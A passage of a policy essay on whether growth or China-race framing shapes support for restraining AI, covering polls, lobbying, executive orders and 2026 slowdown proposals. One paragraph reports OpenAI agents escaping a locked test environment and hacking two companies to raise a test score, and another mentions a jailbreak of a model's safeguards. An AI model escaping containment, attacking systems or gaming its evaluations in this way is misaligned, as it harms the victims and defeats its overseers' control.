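Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other. Zhang and Dafoe report that 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. That is a substantial group, though smaller than the near-zero correlation would suggest. Even among people who had read about the danger of an arms race, the correlation reached only −0.12, according to *Appendix C*. Support for military AI is therefore a very weak predictor of whether someone would accept an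 agreement with China.

### Optimistic and pessimistic economic stories

A more recent experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested something closer to the growth frame. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy saw one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

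Among respondents who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0, so hearing about benefits did not cancel the effect of hearing about harms. In the formal models, a growth-minded person may reject restraint because they think the risk is tiny. The experiment suggests that optimistic talk makes people slightly more likely to reject restraint.

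The optimistic politician also promised to promote AI, and the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from it, so respondents may have reacted to the promise as much as to the description. "Intervention" could also mean subsidies, and the optimistic story did raise support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. All three stories slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, perhaps just because they made people think about the subject.

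The harm in these stories is unemployment, so the results are weak evidence of how people view a technology that might escape human control. A person could support taxing robots without having an opinion on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Changing what people said was also easier than getting them to act. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did. People who had read the optimistic or balanced story were about three points less willing to sign than the control group.

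### American leadership, with and without China

The two frames imply different reasons for wanting to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) looks for these reasons in a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. RAND asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and how concerned respondents would be if China became the leader. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% answered 10 for the importance of American leadership and 38% answered 10 for their concern about China. On both questions, 72% answered 6 or higher.

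Naming China therefore seems to make no difference, but RAND did not assign the wording at random. It asked separate questions about the importance of American leadership and concern about Chinese leadership, and similar totals could arise for different reasons. RAND found some sign of this. People who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership more important, even after RAND accounted for sex, age and education, but they were not clearly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead to seize the opportunities of AI, while their worry about China comes from a broader rivalry. That is plausible, but people who use AI a lot may differ from others in many ways RAND did not measure.

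The public looks less devoted to winning when a poll uses a different answer scale. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Among Republicans, 54% thought it important, compared with 34% of Democrats. RAND's figure of 72% is far higher, but it counts everyone above the middle of the scale. Pew's 43% is much closer to the 37% who chose the highest score in RAND's poll, so the two polls don't show that Americans lost interest in leading.

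Neither poll asked what people would give up for leadership, so a voter can rate both safety and leadership 10 out of 10. A politician can quote whichever rating supports their position.

### Forced choices

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters to choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. More Republicans chose the rules than opposed them, though support was higher among Democrats and independents.

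In a Change Research survey of March 2025, majorities of these voters also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. Like many of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, they wanted both safety and the lead, but mostly chose safety when they could have only one.

The result undermines the claim that voters would punish a politician for accepting such a trade, but it doesn't show that they would accept a halt. "Stricter rules" could mean mild ones, and the question presented losing the lead only as a possibility, while someone who fully accepts the advantage frame would call the loss nearly certain and permanent. Voters might also change their minds if an opponent spent months telling them that China was pulling ahead.

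Support for a policy can depend more on the alternative offered than on the policy itself. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling organisation, gave 1,007 likely voters several forced choices. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's over no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban over mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could truthfully report either number as public support for a halt, though the 63% mostly reflects how much people dislike having no rules.

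The same poll suggests that presenting a restraint on AI as a security measure does not always increase support for it. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, while government testing on national security grounds had 59%. Republicans supported the security testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, but 72% of each party supported the safety testing. The two proposals differed in more than their labels, so this is only weak evidence.

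The institute's wording also favoured standards. It described them as preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but the case against regulation included no equally vivid danger. If it had included a warning about Chinese dominance, the margin of 78% to 8% for standards over no regulation would probably have been smaller.

Small changes in wording matter much less than which alternatives a poll offers. Corvino and Li compare their Chinese students' answers about a six-month pause with American polls from 2023. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording. The research institute Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a question saying that "some" technology leaders, rather than "more than 1,000", had signed the letter calling for the pause. Part of that gap may come from differences between the samples. All these figures are well above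 the 35% among the Chinese students.

### Preferences about regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report the broadest comparison across countries. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

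Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Across all countries, they chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

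That smaller preference disappeared in the two countries with the most advanced AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, as in trade and environmental politics. Governments fit this pattern only in part. Indian and British respondents preferred international rules, but their governments, like those of the United States and China, did not sign the September call for mandatory testing when it appeared.

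Chinese and Indian respondents had the weakest preference for safety over innovation, and in China it was not reliably different from zero. Lundgren and Tallberg think this may reflect a stronger desire for growth through technology. If so, the growth frame works against restraint in these countries, as India's official guidelines would suggest. However, the experiment randomly varied the features of regulation, not how AI was described, so it can show what people in each country prefer but not whether hearing about growth caused those preferences.

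People who thought AI was riskier preferred safety more strongly and were more supportive of regulation in general. Among American local officials, however, expected harm barely predicted support for regulation. The two surveys measured risk differently, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that officials think like everyone else.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare "elite" respondents, defined as people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with the rest. The elite respondents preferred safety less strongly and government rules more strongly, but did not differ on international governance. However, this definition of "elite" covers many professionals outside government and few senior officials.

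### Whether officials respond as the public does

Foreign policy researchers have often run the same experiment on officials and on the public. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 such comparisons from 26 studies and found no significant difference between the two groups' responses in 88% of them. If that applies to AI, experiments on the public are a fair guide to how elites would respond.

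Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the calculation but found a problem with this conclusion. Only 28 of the treatments significantly affected the public, and only 30 affected elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike. Elites and the public responded significantly differently to 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because selecting treatments that affected one group also selects some whose apparent effect was due to chance. Guntermann and Lenz consider the treatments too few to support strong conclusions.

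Elites may also differ from the public without being resistant to persuasion. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, asked 985 Americans and 147 State Department employees which of two invented countries it would be more justified to attack. Both groups were more reluctant to attack democracies and American allies, but nearly all the effects were substantially larger among the State Department employees. A description of AI that barely moves the public might therefore move professionals more, especially if it concerns something they know well. The reverse is also possible, since professionals who have heard the race argument many times may learn nothing new from it.

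In an experiment in late 2021, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. The emails, assigned at random, told a story about AI, gave expert information about it or only introduced the think tank helping with the study. Those with stories or information stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

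Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain introduction, and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the introduction, 13.4% would have responded to a story. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators responded equally to competition and ethics, whatever their party. A story about China is not the only way to get their attention.

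But the experiment counted clicking a link, registering for a webinar or attending one as engagement. A legislator could do any of these to regulate AI or to defend it from regulation, and an assistant may have clicked the link instead. The competition emails also combined economic and geopolitical arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the growth frame from that of the advantage frame.

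Even if descriptions of AI don't influence officials, public opinion might, but only if officials know what the public thinks. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite with 13,687 members of the American public in surveys between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official who makes the same mistake about AI may assume that voters would reject an agreement with China, regardless of poll results.

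### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives officials the growth and advantage messages and then measures their willingness to restrain AI. An experiment that did so would randomly assign officials in several countries to three groups. One would read a description of AI as a source of economic growth, and another a description of AI as a source of strategic advantage. The control group would read something unrelated so that, unlike Zhang and Dafoe's control group, it would not already be thinking about a race. The two AI messages should be equally long, come from equally respected sources and recommend no policy.

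Researchers should measure support for several levels of restraint, from testing before release to a halt. They should ask about each limit both as a unilateral step and as a verified agreement with rivals, since an official may sensibly refuse to act alone but accept a verified agreement.

The researchers should also ask officials how much they think there is to gain, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they expect rivals to hold back. The advantage message might make officials see both more to gain and more danger, which could leave average support for a halt unchanged while changing many people's reasons. Half of each group could also read a short account of the danger of losing control of AI, to test whether it affects people differently when they have just read about dominance.

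Finding enough officials would be hard. When opinion is about evenly divided, each of two groups needs roughly

n ≈ 4 / d²

people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the 5% level. A difference of 10 percentage points requires about 400 people per group. The 111 people in the survey of American national security practitioners, split into two groups, would be enough only for a difference of about 27 points. That is four times the effect of the pessimistic story in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. Having each official judge several proposals would help, as it did with the 147 State Department employees.

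*Elite Experiments* (2021), a Duck of Minerva article by researchers who study foreign policy elites, argues that experiments on elites are less difficult than many scholars believe, as long as they are planned carefully enough to persuade officials to take part.

China would be the hardest country to include, and its answers would matter most. Officials there may give the politically safe answer whichever message they receive, which would make the messages seem to have no effect. Researchers could start with Chinese academics who advise the government and ask them to judge many proposals that differ in several features at once, so that no single answer reveals much about their politics.

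## How the race argument is used in lobbying and regulation

No experiment has shown whether talk of a race with China makes officials less willing to restrain AI. The closest evidence comes from disputes over actual rules, in which opponents of a limit often say it would help China. This argument may have changed some decisions. It may also have given a respectable reason to people who already opposed the limits because they disliked regulation or stood to lose money from it.

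### Who talks about a race, and what they ask for

In *Mainframes*, the Georgetown research centre CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It looked for descriptions of AI as a competition, from "arms race" to "battle for talent", which is a much broader category than the advantage frame. It then sorted these descriptions by whether they explained the state of the world, criticised the idea of a competition, or tried to motivate people to change the status quo.

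Most of the articles used the idea of competition to explain rather than to motivate. The Americans who most often used it to motivate came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments did so most often. The competition frame's share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, before officials in Washington began to worry about China's AI plans. In a follow-up covering more than seven million articles, CSET found that competition was still a more common frame than killer robots, an economic gold rush or a world without work.

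Defense One covers military affairs and publishes many opinion pieces, which may partly explain why defence officials rank so high. CSET's categories also do not separate calls for more research money from calls for less regulation.

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines what technology companies wanted when they invoked China. Transformer, whose editor co-wrote the paper, gives examples from this research. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, cited China when arguing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, including in support of faster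 data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

A real threat can justify many measures, but it would be odd if those measures always profited the person citing it. Samm Sacks of New America calls it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, even people who doubt there is a race have reason to mention it, so mentioning it is weak evidence that they believe in it.

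People arguing for lighter American rules can also cite China as either too strict or too lax a regulator. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes one speaker who warned senators against adopting China's regulations and another who wanted to preserve the American lead. David Sacks, by contrast, complained that Biden's executive order had burdened American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Both descriptions of China can be partly right, since Beijing controls content tightly but sets no limit on capability.

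### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

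The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He may have had other reasons that he left out of the message, but they need not have involved China. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and fear of losing companies to Texas can be reason enough for a governor to veto a bill.

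A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then DeepSeek's success had made Chinese competition much more credible. If fear of China had decided the earlier veto, Newsom should have been more reluctant to sign a bill in 2025, so the difference in what the two bills required probably mattered more.

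### The attempts to block state laws

Companies that cannot stop a state law can ask the federal government to override it. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules might undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both companies. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the arms race to China.

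The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed. Republican governors had defended their states' right to make laws, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians. These opponents could reject the moratorium without denying that there was a race with China, as long as they cared more about something else.

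Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. But in May 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien 2026) reported that the White House had objected to state laws because they could curb growth. The administration can hold both views, but its policy evidently does not depend on the race argument alone.

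Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, raised over $100 million for the 2026 elections to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer. In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements with a similar message, and the group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. This spending shows how much the donors want lighter rules, and perhaps which argument their consultants expect to work, but it doesn't show why the donors want lighter rules.

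### "Mutually assured deregulation"

Abiri calls the reasoning behind such campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country should give up safety oversight to win the race, then impose rules from a position of strength. Abiri does not dispute that national security should come first, but asks whether deregulation would provide it. The claim that it would depends on three assumptions.

The race argument against regulation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the lead gained by moving fast will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows development substantially, whereas Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that winning without safeguards leaves the country safer overall. Abiri expects it to leave the country less safe,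 with more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. If every country drops its safeguards to keep up, each is exposed to the accidents and misuse of all the others.

The claim that leads are short can support either side of the argument. A rule that delays a model by a few months could erase a lead of that length, although the country might regain it just as quickly. Much of the research on innovation that Abiri cites concerns environmental rules. A carmaker that has to cut emissions can still sell cars, but a developer barred from releasing a model cannot sell it.

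Abiri's point about overall safety is harder to answer, because an unsafe American model can harm Americans whatever China does. Testing whether American models can help people develop biological weapons is therefore useful even in a race. But such tests would not protect anyone from an equally dangerous Chinese model that people can download.

Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories, but accepts that security concerns are also central to it. Abiri finds a comparable pattern in Beijing. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and content controls. Beijing may have dropped the requirement to get ahead of the United States or simply to help its companies grow, and Abiri concedes that the evidence on Chinese motives is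 circumstantial.

### Whether the race is a fiction

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the further claim that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If so, rules that bound all American developers equally would remove much of the pressure to hurry.

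Even if China is not racing now, Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to start if the fiction of a race takes hold. The story can also expose people to attack for talking to the other side. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists at a panel on Capitol Hill. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports, and the head of the Meta-funded group said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. If such attacks discourage contact, each country will have less chance to learn that the other is not racing.

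The evidence that American race talk makes China speed up is still mostly anecdotal. To show it, researchers would have to separate the effect of the talk from that of American chip controls, which give Beijing a more concrete reason to compete. Race talk also doesn't always prevent diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. At about the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported plans for official talks with China, which he would lead.

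"Fiction" is also too strong a word for the competition as a whole. American fears date from a real document, China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which one independent index briefly ranked as the best open-weight model, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, says that Chinese systems can already contribute to cyberattacks and argues that the size of their lag behind American systems is not the only thing that matters. David Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, warns that China's shortage of computing power will last only if American and allied policy preserves it.

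These are good reasons for cyber defence, and perhaps for export controls, but weaker reasons against testing American models. *Red Lines* itself proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, so it treats testing as useful in the competition.

Many people who use the race argument probably believe it, as both Transformer and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues add that others may be inflating the threat, and compare them with earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign dangers to get the policies they wanted. The same person can have both motives, since it is easy to believe something that is good for one's business.

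### The order on access before release

In spring 2026, fears about security began to produce support for controls. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software, and in April Bessent and the Federal Reserve chairman, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. The White House then drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 90 days before wider release. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as about the most modest intervention the federal government could put on paper.

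Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned him that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead.

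The race argument seems to have changed Trump's mind about signing the AI executive order within hours, but there are several other explanations. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Others in the industry wondered why the Treasury would have a leading role in cybersecurity. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

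Accounts also differ about who persuaded Trump to stop the order. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had helped, but The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) carries denials from Musk and Meta, who said the conversations took place after the decision. At least one company, OpenAI, reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days later. The main change gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. China's position had hardly changed in twelve days, so the race argument at most delayed the order briefly and helped shorten the period of access. The 30-day limit, which falls between 14 and 90, also looks like the result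 of ordinary bargaining over a burden on companies.

The objection to the draft makes more sense in a race for customers than in a race to superintelligence. A developer waiting to release a model can still use it for research, so the wait does little to slow self-improvement. The developer does lose sales, though, and if the American lead is only two or three months, as The Cipher Brief's article estimated, a 90-day wait could let a Chinese company release a comparable product first.

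According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the signed order cites "national security considerations", but the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Security language made testing acceptable to an administration that rejects regulation. It also brought secrecy, since the tests that decide which models the order covers are classified. Critics cited by Internet Governance Project complained that companies had no written standards to follow and no way to appeal. They also doubted that review was voluntary in practice, because customers might refuse a model that had not passed it.

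### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a much harsher control, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In a statement quoted in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The department relied on export controls, which it had never used in this way. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the result the mandatory approval system that Trump's order had ruled out ten days earlier.

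According to Anthropic, the government believed it had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic replied that the risk was no different from that of other models on the market and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. A ban on foreigners was a poor response to the danger, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well, but it was a better fit for the available law.

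Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration before the June directive. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. In March Judge Rita Lin wrote that the law did not support branding a company a potential saboteur "for expressing disagreement with the government", as quoted in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Because of this history, some observers thought the directive came from pique more than concern for national security, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*.

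The administration's chip policy also makes it hard to find a consistent strategy. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* reports that since January 2026 the Commerce Department had been willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, with a 25% charge on each shipment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it baffling that the government would loosen chip controls for China while keeping American models from close allies. Selling the chips conflicts with the goal of reaching superintelligence first, and cutting off foreign customers conflicts with the goal of making the world depend on American technology, so neither goal explains both policies.

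After two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. He lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The directive had severely limited who could use the models, but it did not limit how capable Anthropic's next models could be.

Security arguments could also support a limit on research itself, and the motive might be just as hard to identify. Suppose an agency that protects its own country's communications and intercepts foreign ones asked AI companies to stop looking for ways to break codes. It might want to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, or to keep a useful weapon for its own country. A pause would serve either aim, so the request alone would not show whether the agency wanted restraint or an advantage.

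### Separating conviction from convenience

Knowing whether Sacks believes that China could win would not tell us whether his call changed Trump's decision. A president can be persuaded by an argument that the lobbyist privately doubts, or ignore one that the lobbyist believes. Even if the argument persuaded Trump, he might have refused for another reason.

In the disputes over new rules, the race argument failed to stop California's legislature, the Senate or, in the end, the June order. Its clearest effect was on one man who already disliked regulation. That suggests it works best on people who are inclined to agree. But well-known disputes are a biased sample, because they leave out any bill that a legislator never introduced for fear that colleagues would call it a gift to China.

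A company's lobbying is much more convincing evidence of what it believes when the policy it asks for would hurt its business, as when a chipmaker asks the government to restrict its own exports. Anthropic and Nvidia take opposite positions on chip exports, but each position suits the company's business. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies began to look abroad once controls on hardware limited their profits.

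Private remarks also help show whether people believe the race argument. When Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the government for OpenAI in 2017, he told intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Biden's officials, by contrast, seem to have been sincere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who found them "unusually blunt in private" about trying to keep China from winning. Conversations with reporters are not fully private, but these officials were evidently not mentioning China only to please the public. Internal emails and early drafts would be stronger evidence.

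People who make the race argument sincerely should also change their position when the facts change. Someone who opposes mandatory testing only because China would not test its models should drop the objection if China adopted tests that outsiders could verify. Researchers could ask opponents in advance what Chinese conduct would change their vote. Those who could name none would probably have another reason. Researchers could test claims about deadlines in a similar way. Anthropic writes that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of competition with China. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* treats this claim as part of a rhetorical strategy. That interpretation will look stronger if the period passes without the expected change and the company then announces a new deadline for the same policy.

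Comparing legislators' votes on different kinds of AI rules would help show whether the race argument influences them. Rules for software that selects job applicants, for example, have almost no bearing on who builds superintelligence first. If legislators who cite China when they oppose testing frontier models also oppose these rules, the simpler explanation is that they dislike regulation in general. If they support these rules, the race argument is more likely to be affecting their votes.

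## The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026 and the response in Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the head of a leading American developer proposed slowing AI development, the heads of two rivals publicly agreed with him, and officials in Washington and Beijing responded. Politicians who cite China when they oppose safety rules seldom have to say which limits they would accept, and the proposal brought them closer to having to do so. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether national elites will restrain advanced AI. But the proposal came with a request for tighter controls on China, so Chinese officials never had to respond to a proposal for restraint alone.

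### From the summer incidents to the September call

Worry inside the companies had been growing for months. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

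On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the model broke in to get a higher score on an internal test. The agents had got past limits that OpenAI expected to hold, though they had not turned against humanity.

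A week later, on 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed.

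### What the companies proposed

The July statement's one request, which SmarterX reproduces, was for Washington to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the means to slow AI down and were not yet asking for a slowdown, although CNN reported that they had urged the government to slow it down. Someone could sign while hoping that nobody would ever need those means. OpenAI's statement of support, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

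The word "automated" limits the request to AI that does AI research. Hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing systems, so someone who values AI for economic growth would give up little. The request does not mention China or the American lead.

Amodei asked for a slowdown now, partly because AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer. He wanted work on preventing risks to have time to catch up. He expected progress to "still seem fast" and did not propose a halt.

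*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plan, under which leading companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, to watch how the companies handle safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The US government and other democracies would help the companies coordinate and would also regulate them. The United States and other countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though Amodei acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

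He also wanted to protect the American lead by strengthening controls on chip exports to China and cracking down on Chinese developers that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Without such measures, an American slowdown could erase the lead. Suppose, hypothetically, that American laboratories are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese laboratories keep theirs. China then gains half a month every month and catches up in a year. A lead of two or three months, which is The Cipher Brief's estimate, would last only four to six months. The United States would keep its full lead only if China's pace also halved, either because Beijing agreed to slow down or because Chinese laboratories lacked chips.

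If Chinese laboratories depend on American discoveries, an American slowdown would give them less to follow, and the American lead would last longer. But the two ways of slowing China, chip controls and an agreement, also work against each other, because the controls give Beijing a reason to doubt that an agreement would be fair. Amodei himself told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

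Critics attacked the plan for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that it would help Beijing, while Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. Who is closer to right depends largely on how well the chip controls would work. China would catch up during the slowdown if they failed and fall further behind if they succeeded.

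Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions why Amodei treats a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Bauschard argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This question weakens Amodei's defence of the American lead more than his proposal for a slowdown, because the danger of losing control is a reason to slow down.

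OpenAI had set out its position days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws that strengthened AI safety. He said it would also work with other laboratories, with or without the government, and promote international ways of "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Altman added that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but he did not say how much of the American lead he would give up.

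Musk's support was less specific. He reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". In the summer, he had suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, to test models for dangers to national security.

### The refusals in Washington

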